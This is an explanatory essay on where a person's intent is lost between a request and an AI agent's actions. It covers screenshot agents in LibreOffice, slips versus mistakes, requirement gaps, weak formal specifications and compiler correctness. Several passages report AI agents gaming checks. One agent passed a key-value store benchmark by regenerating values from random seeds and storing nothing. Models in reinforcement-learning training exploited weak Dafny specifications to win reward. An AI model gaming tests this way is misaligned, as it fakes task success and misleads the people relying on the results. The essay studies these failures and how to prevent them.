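# Where intent is lost between an instruction and the action an AI agent takes

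## The layers between a goal and an action

An AI agent is software that carries out a task for a person by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, clicking on a screen or moving a robot arm. Most current agents are built around a model, a large neural network that reads the person's instruction and some record of the situation and produces the next step. The model acts only by writing tool calls, which are structured commands such as "click here" or "run this query". The software around the model, called the harness, carries out each call and reports the result to the model.

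A task takes several forms between what a person wants and what happens. The person starts with an intent, which is what they want to be true afterwards, including conditions they did not state. They put part of it into a request. The request becomes a plan, or a specification, which is a precise, checkable statement of what a program or agent must do. That becomes a program or a tool call, which leads to a low-level action such as a mouse event, a machine instruction or a motor command. The action then has an effect in a file, an account or a room. Each form is a layer, and each conversion of one layer into the next is a translation.

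Several parties help translate a goal into an action. The person writes the request, and a model usually writes the plan and the tool call. The harness passes the call to the operating system, and an application produces the effect. If the agent writes a program, ordinary software called a compiler then translates the source code into machine instructions, and a processor executes them. The chain can be shorter in a robot. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction as input, may produce motor commands in one step.

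A task can fail because of an error in just one of the layers that translate a goal into an action. It can also fail without any such error if the request left out something that mattered to the person.

### One slide, three clicks

In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work from screenshots alone. In one example, a user of LibreOffice Impress, a free presentation editor, asks, "Could you help me add slide transition 'dissolve' to my first page?" The first slide is already selected. Three versions of an agent were given the task. One had no memory of earlier tasks, one could consult full screenshots from them, and one could consult small crops showing only the part of the screen where an earlier action took effect. The figure comparing the three illustrates the method and does not report measurements, but it includes the commands each version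 issued, so a reader can trace the request down to the pixel.

The version with cropped screenshots succeeded. Its chain ran as follows.

| Layer | In the slide task | Who or what produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A first slide that dissolves into view, with the rest of the presentation as it was | The person |
| Request | Add the "dissolve" transition to my first page | The person |
| Plan | Open the transition settings, then choose Dissolve | The model |
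| Described step | Click the Slide Transition icon on the right | The model |
| Tool call | Click at (1888, 438) | The model |
| Low-level action | A pointer movement and a button press | The harness and the operating system |
| Effect | The Slide Transition panel opens | Impress |

The intent and plan rows are reconstructions. Nobody recorded the intent. This version of the agent divides each instruction into subtasks before it acts, but Choi and colleagues do not print the list for this task, so the plan above follows the program's own instructions. The described step comes from a comment the model wrote beside its command.

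The study's desktop tasks use a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so a click at (1888, 438) lands 32 pixels from the right edge, on the strip of sidebar icons. The version with full screenshots wrote almost the same comment, naming the same icon on the right, but clicked at (1614, 489), which is 274 pixels too far left and 51 too low. The version without memory clicked the Slide menu at (414, 74) instead of aiming for the icon, then moved the pointer down and clicked at (513, 103) on an entry described in its comment only as "likely".

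The guess was reasonable. LibreOffice's *Slide Transition* help page lists the View menu and the sidebar as ways to reach the setting. It also mentions the Slide menu, but only in a tip for people using the Slide Sorter to change several slides at once.

Neither attempt added the transition, so someone looking only at the slide could not tell the two failures apart, yet they need different fixes. The agent that opened the wrong menu lacked knowledge of where the setting is in Impress. The agent that missed the icon had that knowledge but failed at grounding, which means linking a description such as "the Slide Transition icon" to a particular place or object. Choi and colleagues separate the cases by comparing the model's reasoning with its click. They count a grounding error only when the reasoning names the right target but the coordinates miss it. They classify opening the wrong menu as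 "hidden operation blindness", their term for failing to find an operation that stays hidden until another action reveals it.

The successful click did not change the slide either. According to LibreOffice, the user selects a slide, opens Slide Transition and then picks an effect from a list, so the click at (1888, 438) completes only the middle step. All three presentations still lack the transition, and the only sign of success is an open panel. The agent has to work through the same layers again to choose Dissolve.

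Choi and colleagues write this repeated descent as a formula. At step *t* the agent draws an action

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *I*, *h*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *R*ₜ),

where π is the model, *I* the instruction, *h*ₜ up to three recent pairs of screenshot and action, *o*ₜ the current screenshot and *R*ₜ whatever the agent has retrieved from memory. The computer then responds with a new screenshot. The person's intent is not among the inputs; the instruction stands in for it. The formula also treats the model's work as one operation, although the table divides that work into a plan, a described step and a tool call. An outsider can inspect those layers separately only to the extent that the model writes them down, as it did here in a comment.

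Because each screenshot informs the next decision, an error in a lower layer can also affect the layers above it. In another of the study's cases, an agent had to stream a video in the media player VLC. It reached the correct dialog, missed the Play button, and assumed that it had finished. The missed click left the agent with a false belief about the state of the task, which better aim on the next click would not have corrected.

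### Unstated, dropped and inexpressible

Information can go missing between two layers in three ways, and each has its own remedy.

Intent may be *unstated*, meaning that the upper layer never contained it. LibreOffice defines a transition as the effect that plays when a slide appears during a show, so a person who pictures the first slide dissolving into the second needs the setting on slide two. If an agent obeys the seemingly complete slide request and puts Dissolve on slide one, the person gets the wrong effect even if every later translation is perfect. The same panel offers a duration, a sound and a button that applies the transition to all slides. The request mentions none of them, though most people would be annoyed to find the whole presentation altered.

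Such gaps are common in the tasks developers use to test agents. The research group Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks, and says it requires agents to interpret ambiguous instructions, among other things. Its sample task asks for a duplicate of the last two slides but does not specify where the copies should go. Software in the lower layers cannot recover that detail from the request, so the agent has to ask or infer it from something else it knows.

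Information may instead be *dropped*, meaning that the upper layer contained it and the lower layer had room for it, but the translation lost it. Better translation can fix this. The click at (1614, 489) is a clear example, since the comment identified the icon and a pair of coordinates can point to it.

Or the information may be *inexpressible*, because the lower layer cannot represent it. Impress saves presentations in the .odp format, which PowerPoint can also write. Microsoft lists five PowerPoint transitions that the format does not support: Blinds, Cut, Strips, Comb and Newsflash. If a person asks for Comb and wants an .odp file, the agent cannot preserve the effect, however carefully it clicks. It can choose another format or tell the person.

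Someone who sees only the result cannot always tell whether a detail was dropped or could not be expressed. In May 2026 a user wrote to LibreOffice's mailing list that the dissolve transitions in his .odp file had become straight cuts after conversion to PowerPoint's format, and asked whether the conversion was at fault. Robert (2026), who replied, did not know and suggested opening the .odp file directly in PowerPoint.

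The click on the wrong menu is harder to assign to a layer. Neither the request nor the screen showed where Impress keeps its transitions, so the model had to choose a route itself, and it chose a bad one. Translating a request into a lower layer normally means adding details. A tool call specifies things the request doesn't, such as a menu, an icon and a pixel, and the person doesn't care about most of them. The translation can add these details freely as long as the result stays within what the upper layer permits. For compilers, this requirement is called semantic preservation, and it is exact because the translated program must behave only in ways its source allows, whereas a request in English doesn't define exactly what it permits.

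### Mistakes and slips

Psychologists sorted human errors along similar lines long before screen agents existed. Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, a report for the US military's research agencies, used "mistakes" for errors made in or before forming an intention and "slips" for errors in carrying it out. By intention, he meant the highest-level specification of an action.

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason (2008) turns the distinction into a series of questions. He asks whether the person intended to act, then whether the actions went as planned, then whether they achieved the desired outcome. An error is a slip if the actions departed from the plan, or a lapse if they did so because memory failed. It is a mistake if the actions followed the plan but the plan was inadequate. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5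 has made a slip, while one who applies the wrong formula when adjusting an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake, even if the arithmetic and handwriting are faultless.

By these questions, the agent that opened the Slide menu made a mistake and the agent that missed the icon made a slip. The labels fit less well when the chain has more than two layers. "Open the Slide menu" is a faulty plan relative to the click below it, but a faulty execution of the request above it. Norman also changed where he drew the line between slips and mistakes. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) counts some errors in forming an intention as slips, among them the "description error", in which an incomplete description of the act fits the wrong object. Norman's examples include putting a sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup with the same size of opening, and tossing a dirty shirt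 into the toilet instead of the laundry basket.

An AI agent adds a further complication because it acts on someone else's intention, which it has to infer from a request. A person acting on their own intention doesn't need to do this. If the model misreads the request, it can carry out its interpretation without error and still not do what the person intended.

The old distinction between slips and mistakes is still useful for thinking about detection. Reason, in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety body, judges mistakes much harder to detect than slips, partly because it is not always obvious what a good plan would have been. Mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods, and people may dispute them even after someone points them out.

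### The interface problem

Philosophers have asked how an intention can lead to movement. In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) imagine someone strapped to a spinning wheel that is about to plunge them into freezing water. There is a lever on the right and a button on the left. The person decides that the lever offers the better chance, and their hand reaches for it, grasps it and pulls.

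The example involves two mental states, an intention and a motor representation. The intention is sentence-like. It can serve as a premise in reasoning, and it can be general. For example, a person can intend to cross seven bridges in 48 hours without having chosen the bridges. The motor representation guides the hand's reach and grip. Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that the two differ in format, as written directions differ from a line on a map. Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which people judge whether a rotated picture shows a left or a right hand. Most people do worse when the hand is in a position that would be awkward for a real one, but they show no such effect in a comparable task with rotated letters. This difference between hands and letters disappears in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation.

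If intentions and motor representations have different formats, we need to explain why the hand goes to the lever the person chose, which is called the interface problem. Neither state follows simply from what a person sees, so it isn't enough to say that the sight of the lever triggers both. The brain might translate one format into the other, but the two philosophers object that nothing is known about such a process. They propose that an intention can point to an action instead of describing it. The instruction "Follow this route!" doesn't need to describe the route if a map lies on the table, and an intention to "do that" may likewise get its content from a motor representation.

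A screen agent does have this translation, because engineers trained a network to perform it. Both the comment that names an icon and the resulting coordinates can be recorded, but comparing the two formats is still difficult. Butterfill and Sinigaglia note that a person who hears directions and then sees a line on a map must translate before judging whether the two are the same route. Similarly, software that checks whether (1888, 438) matches "the Slide Transition icon on the right" must find the icon in the screenshot for itself, and it may make the same kind of mistake as the agent.

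A representation's format also limits what it can express. A map, for example, cannot express the sentence "There could not be a mountain whose summit is inaccessible." Similarly, a pair of coordinates cannot express the instruction "and leave the other slides alone".

### What a check can catch

One incident in Norman's collection shows the problem of checking in ordinary speech. A van driver wanted the passenger to adjust the right-hand mirror but asked them to adjust the window. The passenger asked what to do, and the driver repeated the request, again saying "window". This went on for several frustrating rounds. Norman's explanation is that the driver's speech monitoring was checking that the word came out properly, which it did, but the error was one level up, in the choice of word.

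He concluded that an intention and an act can be compared only at the same level of specification, and that a complex action therefore needs monitoring at many levels. When a driver turns a steering wheel, one hand moves up and the other moves down, but those movements don't show whether they serve the intention to drive home.

The same reasoning applies to agents. If the layers are numbered from 0, the intent, to *n*, the effect, then a check that compares layer *i* with a later layer *j* can catch only losses that arise between them, however well it works. It treats layer *i* as correct, so it cannot detect anything already missing there. It also cannot detect errors after layer *j*, because they have not happened yet or leave no trace in what it examines. Even between the two layers, a check may still miss losses, for instance by misreading a screenshot.

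In the slide task, comparing the model's comment with its click exposes the miss at (1614, 489). The same comparison does not flag the click on the Slide menu, provided the pointer did land there, because the comment and click agree. Comparing the plan with the request would not reveal the missed icon, since the plan was sound. Opening the finished presentation and looking for Dissolve on the first slide catches both failures but does not show which translation caused them. This check would also pass a presentation in which the agent had put Dissolve on every slide, unless it also covers the other slides.

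All of these checks use the request, or a layer below it, as their standard. If the person wanted the first slide to dissolve into the second, the agent's work still passes every check, and the person discovers the error when they run the slideshow.

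## From a request to a specification and a program

Suppose someone gives a coding agent the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list [1,2,3,2,4], the person may want [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1,3,4], which leaves out every number that occurred more than once. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the code that a model typically writes in reply:

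```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

This function keeps the first copy of each number, so it returns [1,2,3,4]. It runs without error and passes any test on a list without repeats, so a person who wanted [1,3,4] may not notice the mistake for some time. Nothing in the request ruled out either meaning, and the model used the one that its training data made more likely.

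A specification can settle the question before anyone writes the program. Lahiri's version is a postcondition, a statement about a function's output that software can check:

```python
# every number in the result occurs once in the original list
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
# every number that occurs once is in the result
assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
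```

The first check rejects [1,2,3,4] because 2 occurs twice in the original list. The second rejects any result that leaves out 1, 3 or 4.

Even this postcondition accepts [4,3,1], since neither check specifies the order. It also accepts [1,1,3,4], because the first check counts copies only in the original list. A program could therefore satisfy this specification for removing duplicates and still return duplicates. One more line would fix that, but someone has to notice that the line is missing.

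Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, calls the translation of informal wishes into checkable specifications "intent formalization". The result can be as small as a single test, which covers one input. A postcondition like the one above can be checked as the program runs, for every input that comes up. In languages such as Dafny, a built-in verifier can prove that the postcondition holds for every possible input. Some specialized languages go further, with specifications complete enough for software to generate the program from them. In all these cases, only the person can say whether the specification is right.

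### Intent, requirements and the world

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, of the University of California, Berkeley, put this difficulty into a more general framework that uses six letters to describe software development.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | Intent | What the people responsible for the software want it to do |
| *R* | Requirements | The part of that intent they have written down |
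| *W* | World | The conditions in which the program will really run, including unknown ones |
| *M* | Environment model | The conditions they assume when they check the program |
| *P* | Program | The code and its configuration |
| *E* | Evaluator | The tests, reviews or proofs that accept or reject the program |

A developer or an agent revises *P* until

*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass.

Neither *I* nor *W* appears in this formula. The evaluator compares the program with the written requirements under assumed conditions, and those requirements and conditions may differ from the ones that matter after release.

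The *requirement gap* is the difference between *I* and *R*. It can come from ambiguity, as in "remove duplicates", or from omission, as in "put and get values", which leaves out whether the values should survive a crash. Requirements can also conflict, such as a strict limit on response time and a rule to encrypt every request, or go out of date as people change their minds.

The *model gap* is the difference between *M* and *W*. A developer might test a program against a simulated online service that does not enforce the real service's request limit. A proof that data survives a crash might assume that the disk saves data at a point when the real disk does not.

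The *evaluation gap* arises when *E* accepts a program that violates *R* under conditions that *M* includes, usually because the tests did not cover the failing case.

### The store that kept no values

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, had AI agents build such stores from scratch, each specialized for a particular workload. The agents proposed a design, wrote the code, measured its speed and tried again. The researchers chose key-value stores partly because correctness looked easy to check. The rule was get(*k*) = last_put(*k*), meaning a read must return the last value written under that key.

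After about a dozen rounds without progress, one run recorded a roughly sixfold jump in speed. A surprised reviewer opened the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The agent had worked out that the benchmark computes each value from its key and a small seed. Its program kept a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. The bytes always matched, so the program passed its correctness tests without storing any values.

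An example specification in the same paper shows why this trick is useful. It lists 250 million keys, 100-byte values and a memory limit of 8 gigabytes. The values would take up 25 gigabytes, but 16-byte seeds would take up only 4, so the program could keep everything in memory.

Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom worked on the store, find two gaps in this case. The requirements did not state that the store must keep the values clients supply, and the benchmark used predictable values where real clients write arbitrary ones. They treat the gaps as independent, meaning that more realistic test data would not supply the missing requirement.

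That diagnosis may be wrong. The example specification does require reads to return the last value written. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-byte values and only 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte seeds, so no program can recover every value from a seed. If the requirement covers arbitrary values, it already rules out the trick. However, the example leaves unstated whether values must survive a restart.

It is also unclear whether the predictable values are a case of the model gap. The example specification gives the size of the values but not how the benchmark generates them. If the environment model allows any 100 bytes, the program violated a stated requirement under conditions that model includes. This is an evaluation gap, and an attempted proof would have exposed it. If the environment model contains only the benchmark's own values, there is a model gap, and a proof would have succeeded. The framework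 doesn't settle which diagnosis is right until someone specifies which values the store should handle.

Liu and colleagues recommend adding randomness to the values in each run and hiding it from the agent. They also recommend restarting the store and putting it under memory pressure during the tests, so that a program has to hold real data.

A second program from the same project shows why a specification should describe the environment. It ran on a record of requests from one of Meta's caches, in which the keys were closely spaced whole numbers. The agent left out the usual hash function, which spreads keys across memory, and used the last bits of each key as its position. With text keys or widely spaced numbers, the store would silently return wrong results. The researchers suggest shuffling the keys in each test run, unless the real system will also have closely spaced numbers. In that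 case, the developer should state this in the specification, which makes the same code a legitimate optimization.

A simpler requirement gap in the same project came from a specification that set an "8 GB memory budget". The agent sized its index to fill the whole budget, and the program ran out of memory within 30 seconds. The specification's author had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some room. After the researchers added a field for headroom, the same agent left about 15% free. The crash during evaluation revealed this gap, whereas the seed trick was discovered only because a reviewer distrusted a good result.

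Krentsel and colleagues classify the seed trick as reward hacking, a term they use when an automated search selects a program because a requirement gap or model gap improves its score, whether or not there is any intent to deceive. In hallucination, as they describe it, the agent instead makes up a requirement or a fact about the environment. It might delete entries older than thirty days although nobody asked for that, or call an interface that does not exist.

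### What a proof can close

For fixed requirements *R* and a fixed environment model *M*, a proof shows that the program meets *R* in every execution *M* allows. This closes the evaluation gap if the trusted computing base (the verifier and anything else the proof relies on) is correct. Krentsel and colleagues argue that a proof cannot close the other two gaps in an open, changing world.

Their argument about requirements starts by observing that people can often judge a particular behavior without being able to state the general rule behind it. People also discover some of their wishes only when a case comes up. A manager may realize that large refunds need human approval only after an agent pays out a four-figure refund for the first time. Nobody can list a judgment for every possible execution in advance. Software trained to predict people's judgments would not solve this problem either,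 because it could match every past judgment and still get the next one wrong.

A proof relies on the environment model *M*, so it cannot show that *M* includes everything important. A more detailed model has the same problem. The world also changes after the proof is finished.

Part of this argument is true by definition, since *I* and *W* do not occur in the statement that the verifier proves. Whether the remaining gaps matter in practice has to be tested, and *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clean test. In its system, a model writes Dafny programs and proofs for competition problems and repairs them when verification fails. The researchers converted the verified programs for easy and medium problems to Python and ran the competition's original tests. Only 38 of the 127 programs passed. Another 83 exceeded the time limit and 6 exceeded the memory limit,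 but none failed because of a wrong answer. Some of the slowness comes from the conversion to Python, so not every failure reflects a poor algorithm, but the specifications described the right output and generally did not restrict the time or memory used to compute it.

Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions for narrow tasks. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible input pairs and an exact requirement to output (*x* + *y*) mod 256. Both outer gaps can close for that property, though not for the circuit's speed or heat tolerance. The requirement gap also narrows when an agent improves an existing program, because the old program records many decisions that a written specification might omit. Compiler proofs similarly benefit from having a source program whose behavior the compiler must preserve. In mathematics, the formal system is the relevant world, so there is hardly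 any model gap, but someone can still translate a conjecture into the wrong formal statement.

A proof can help with requirements indirectly. Writing a formal specification forces people to state their assumptions, and a verifier can show that the specification permits two different answers to the same question. This reveals an ambiguity to ask the person about, although the verifier cannot determine which answer they want.

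### Checking the specification itself

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) describes intent as the set of all programs a person would accept. A specification also defines a set, the programs that satisfy it. Someone who asks for a file at a certain path probably has views on its contents, owner and permissions that the request omits. The specification's set is therefore normally larger, and can include programs the person would not accept. This assumes that the specification is incomplete but not wrong. A specification based on the wrong meaning of "remove duplicates" excludes the programs the person wants.

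Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it accepts all correct behavior and *complete* if it rejects all incorrect behavior. Nobody can compute with the set of correct behaviors in the person's head, so he measures both properties against a test suite *T* of inputs *i* paired with correct outputs *o*.

- A specification *S* is sound with respect to *T* if it accepts every pair (*i*, *o*) in *T*.
- It is complete with respect to *T* if it rejects each pair once an altered output *o*′ has replaced *o*. Because a task may have several right answers, the score is the share of altered outputs that *S* rejects.

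Neither measurement needs a program, so a developer can check the specification before any code exists.

Lahiri applies the idea to a Dafny specification that the model GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two arrays, *a* and *b*. Its main clause is:

```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

The specification requires every number in the result to be in both arrays, and it forbids repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong".

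For the arrays [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the correct output is [2,3]. The specification accepts [2,3], so it is sound on this test. If the output is changed to [2,5], [2] or [], the specification rejects [2,5], because 5 is in neither array, but accepts [2] and []. Its completeness score on these three altered outputs is one in three. The specification accepts an empty list for any pair of arrays, because an empty list has no wrong elements, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification.

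The correction replaces the one-way arrow `==>` with the two-way arrow `<==>`. A number must then be in the result if and only if it is in both arrays, and the specification rejects all three altered outputs. It still accepts [3,2], which is fine unless the person cares about order.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same slip in another language, Lean, which is used for machine-checked proofs. The task is to decide whether a list could have come from rotating a sorted list. A draft specification required only that if the program answers "true", the list has this property, so a program that always answers "false" satisfies it. The researchers' system catches the error by taking an input with a known answer and searching at random for other outputs that the specification accepts.

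This method revealed defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in two published benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. Researchers judge models against these specifications, so a defect can make a wrong program count as correct. Random testing requires few resources, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the specification is complete.

Tests have a further weakness when a model writes them together with the specification, because both can reflect the same misreading of the request. A model that takes "remove duplicates" to mean "keep one copy" may give [1,2,3,4] as the expected output and write a specification to match. That specification would score perfectly on soundness and completeness despite being wrong.

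### Programs proved against weak specifications

Verified software had weak specifications before AI agents wrote any of it. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues, who examined three formally verified distributed systems and found faults in their specifications. One of the systems, IronFleet, carried out each client request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, the program still verified. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and for each bug the verifier accepted an incorrect program. These cases show that specifications written by experts can have serious gaps, but not how common those gaps are.

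Silva and colleagues' tool, DafnyCert, finds such holes without relying on expected outputs. For an input *x*, let *A*(*x*) be the set of outputs a specification allows. The specification is *strong* if *A*(*x*) contains exactly one output for every valid input, and *weak* if it contains more than one for some valid input. The definition assumes the program makes no random choices.

To show that a specification is weak, the tool makes small changes to a verified program and keeps the altered versions that still verify. It then looks for an input on which the original and an altered version give different outputs. To show that a specification is strong, the tool uses Dafny to try to prove that two calls with the same input always return the same output. Dafny reasons about a call using only the method's specification, not its code, so if the proof succeeds, the specification must allow only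 one output for each input. The tool saves either kind of evidence as a certificate that anyone can recheck.

One certificate concerns a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. With one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. The altered program always returns 0, and Dafny accepts it as well.

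Silva and colleagues certified 3,910 methods, which are Dafny's equivalent of functions, from two benchmarks. The tool handled 91.3% of them automatically, and the rest needed extra work. Of the specifications, 3,323 (85%) were weak and 587 were strong. Most of the methods come from VeriEquivBench, whose creators deliberately had a model write one strong and one weak specification for each problem, so the 85% share doesn't estimate how often specifications are weak in practice.

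The errors in the benchmarks' own labels are more informative. Among VeriEquivBench files that contain a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labeled "strong" were weak. People assigned the labels in the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, and made far fewer errors. The totals imply that they labeled 185 specifications strong and that 19 of those, about one in ten, were weak. That is close to the share of defects that Feng and colleagues report for VERINA and CLEVER.

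A weak specification can still be acceptable. The corrected specification for common elements is weak by this definition because it allows any order, and many people would be happy with that. A strong specification can also be wrong. Silva and colleagues found one in Dafny-Synthesis that allows only one output for each input, but that output is not the one the task description requires.

A program may also pass verification with almost no specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three "failure surfaces" that a single figure for verified programs can hide. The verifier may reject the program. It may accept a program whose proof has no link to the intended specification. Or the proof may be linked to that specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the person wanted.

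The paper reran a published method for generating verified Python, using Claude Opus 4.7, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the accompanying specification. This comparison is the paper's headline result, but the check covers only names, not meaning. A good postcondition fails if the model writes it out in full without referring to the specification file.

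A less prominent but more convincing figure is that 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had still proved some things about them, such as that they terminate, but no general statement about their answers. The programs themselves were mostly fine, and 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. The prompt for this method includes an example without a postcondition, so the missing postconditions may reflect the prompt more than any general tendency of models.

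Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects programs whose postconditions lack the link. Even so, 11.48% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.82% failed on another. Faulty specifications could explain these failures, but so could the conversion from Dafny to Rust, the test software, or limits on time and memory. In Breen and colleagues' experiment, resource limits accounted for every failure of a verified program.

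The 1,316 programs that did pass the hidden tests on the second set are better evidence about specifications. Vempaty and colleagues put them through further checks, including whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones, and only 535 passed them all. The other 781 presumably failed because of their specifications, since all of the programs had already passed verification and the hidden tests. It seems that a model can often write a correct program and prove it against a specification that an incorrect program could also satisfy.

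Careful review catches some of these defects. Breen and colleagues had a model compare each specification in their benchmark of 250 competition problems with the original problem statement. The model flagged 14 specifications (5.6%), and the researchers corrected them all before release. One draft represented a selection of objects as a list but did not forbid choosing the same object twice, the same omission as in Lahiri's postcondition. The 5.6% covers only the errors this review found in drafts, so it does not measure how many remain in the published benchmark. The researchers also tried programs that return a constant or an empty output on the 234 problems where this was possible, and none passed verification. That test would catch an error like the one-way arrow, though not subtler ones.

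A loose specification matters more when a model gains from exploiting it. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models by rewarding them for Dafny programs that compiled and verified. Their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and trained a model that could revise its work over several turns, and its success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Both the tasks and the training had changed, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first score came from exploits.

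### Asking before coding

If only the person can say whether a specification is right, the agent needs to ask questions that the person can answer without reading formal logic. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which he and colleagues built to ask users about concrete examples. A model first writes several candidate programs for the request, along with possible tests. TiCoder prioritizes inputs on which the candidates produce different outputs, since the user's answer will rule some candidates out. The user can reply "yes", "no" or "undefined".

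For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", TiCoder proposes a test in which [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] give [2,3], and the user agrees. It then proposes one in which [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] give [2,2]. The user says no, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. For "remove duplicates", a test on [1,2,3,2,4] would be useful because the two meanings give different results, while a test on [1,2,3] would not, since both leave the list unchanged.

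In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged whether AI-generated code was correct. Lahiri, who co-authored the study, reports that they were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. The developers also reported less mental effort with TiCoder. The difference in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance (reported *p* < 0.001), but with so few participants, the true improvement could be much smaller or larger than 44 percentage points.

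The study shows that a few well-chosen examples can help developers judge short programs. The tasks came from benchmarks, so participants checked code against someone else's problem rather than their own wishes. The study does not show whether people without programming experience would benefit, or whether the method works on a large codebase, where Lahiri notes that generating enough alternative programs becomes resource-intensive.

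TiCoder chooses questions by comparing the outputs of candidate programs, so it can also miss ambiguities. If every candidate makes the same assumption, their outputs agree and no question is triggered. For example, if every program handled "remove duplicates" by keeping one copy, the user would not be asked whether to remove every copy instead. Comparing outputs would also miss concerns such as whether data survives a crash, unless the tests included a crash.

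Councilman and colleagues ask the user to confirm a specification instead of examples. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for configuring computers remotely. It restates the request in a formal language designed to read like ordinary English, and the user checks that this specification matches what they meant. Astrogator then compares the generated program with the confirmed specification. On 21 tasks, it verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. These figures cover only the comparison between program and specification, so they don't show how often a user would notice that the specification misstates their wishes.

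Agents cannot ask about everything, so they also need a way to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Krentsel and colleagues propose that an agent ask when plausible readings of the requirements lead to different behavior in some test case, which is close to TiCoder's method. They also propose asking when earlier decisions don't cover a new case, as when an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 meets one above $1,000. If nobody is available to answer, they would limit the agent to actions it can undo. They do not test these proposals. They cite a 2024 system, ClarifyGPT, for the claim that clarifying questions reduce bugs, but give no figures.

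More recently, *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) looked at what conversation adds to the original request in 72 coding projects at Meta, where developers had worked by talking to an AI agent. Its system reads the conversation and the finished code, then writes a specification in plain English. Another agent tests the specification by rebuilding the code from it, without seeing the original code or the conversation. The rebuilt code earns up to 3 points for passing tests, 2 for meeting separately extracted conditions and 1 for an overall match. The average score was 5.06 out of 6, rising to 5.74 after the system revised its specifications.

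In one project, a developer changed a tool that deletes leftover records and wrote a clear summary for reviewers. An agent working from that summary scored only 0.5, while an agent working from the recovered specification scored 6. The summary omitted two rules. The tool must count a failed read separately from a failed delete, and it may skip a customer's records only when two lists are both empty. The comparison is a little unfair to the developer, who wrote the summary to explain the change, not as instructions for rebuilding it. But it shows which details a request has to contain. An agent can learn naming conventions and much of the program's structure from the existing code, but someone has to tell it rules like these two because they aren't written down anywhere.

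Paltenghi and Chandra treat whatever the developer accepted during the session as a sufficient statement of the requirements. If the agent misread the request and the developer did not notice, the recovered specification will include the misreading as a requirement. An agent that rebuilds the code from that specification will reproduce the mistake.

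## From a program to machine code

After a person or an agent writes a program in a language such as C, a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Source code and machine code each have a *semantics*, a mathematical definition of what a program does, so researchers can define semantic preservation exactly and prove that a particular compiler achieves it.

### What a compiler has to preserve

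*A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C with a machine-checked proof that compilation preserves the source program's meaning. Leroy wanted it to be usable for safety-critical software, so it produces code for PowerPC, a processor family popular in avionics.

The proof is about a program's *observable behaviors*. A behavior includes a trace, which lists the program's exchanges with the outside world. Each entry records a call to an external function, such as one that prints a number, with the values the program passed and the value it got back. A behavior also includes one of three outcomes:

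- The program terminates with an exit code.
- The program runs forever.
- The program "goes wrong", meaning that it reaches an operation with no defined result, such as a division by zero.

The running time and the contents of memory are not part of the behavior.

Let *B*(*S*) be the set of behaviors that the source program *S* can have, and *B*(*C*) the set for the compiled program *C*. Leroy's lecture notes *Mechanized semantics* (2010) compare several ways to relate the two sets.

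| Property | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | *B*(*C*) = *B*(*S*) | The two programs can do exactly the same things |
| Backward simulation | *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*S*) | The compiled program does only what the source allows |
| Forward simulation | *B*(*S*) ⊆ *B*(*C*) | The compiled program can do everything the source can do |

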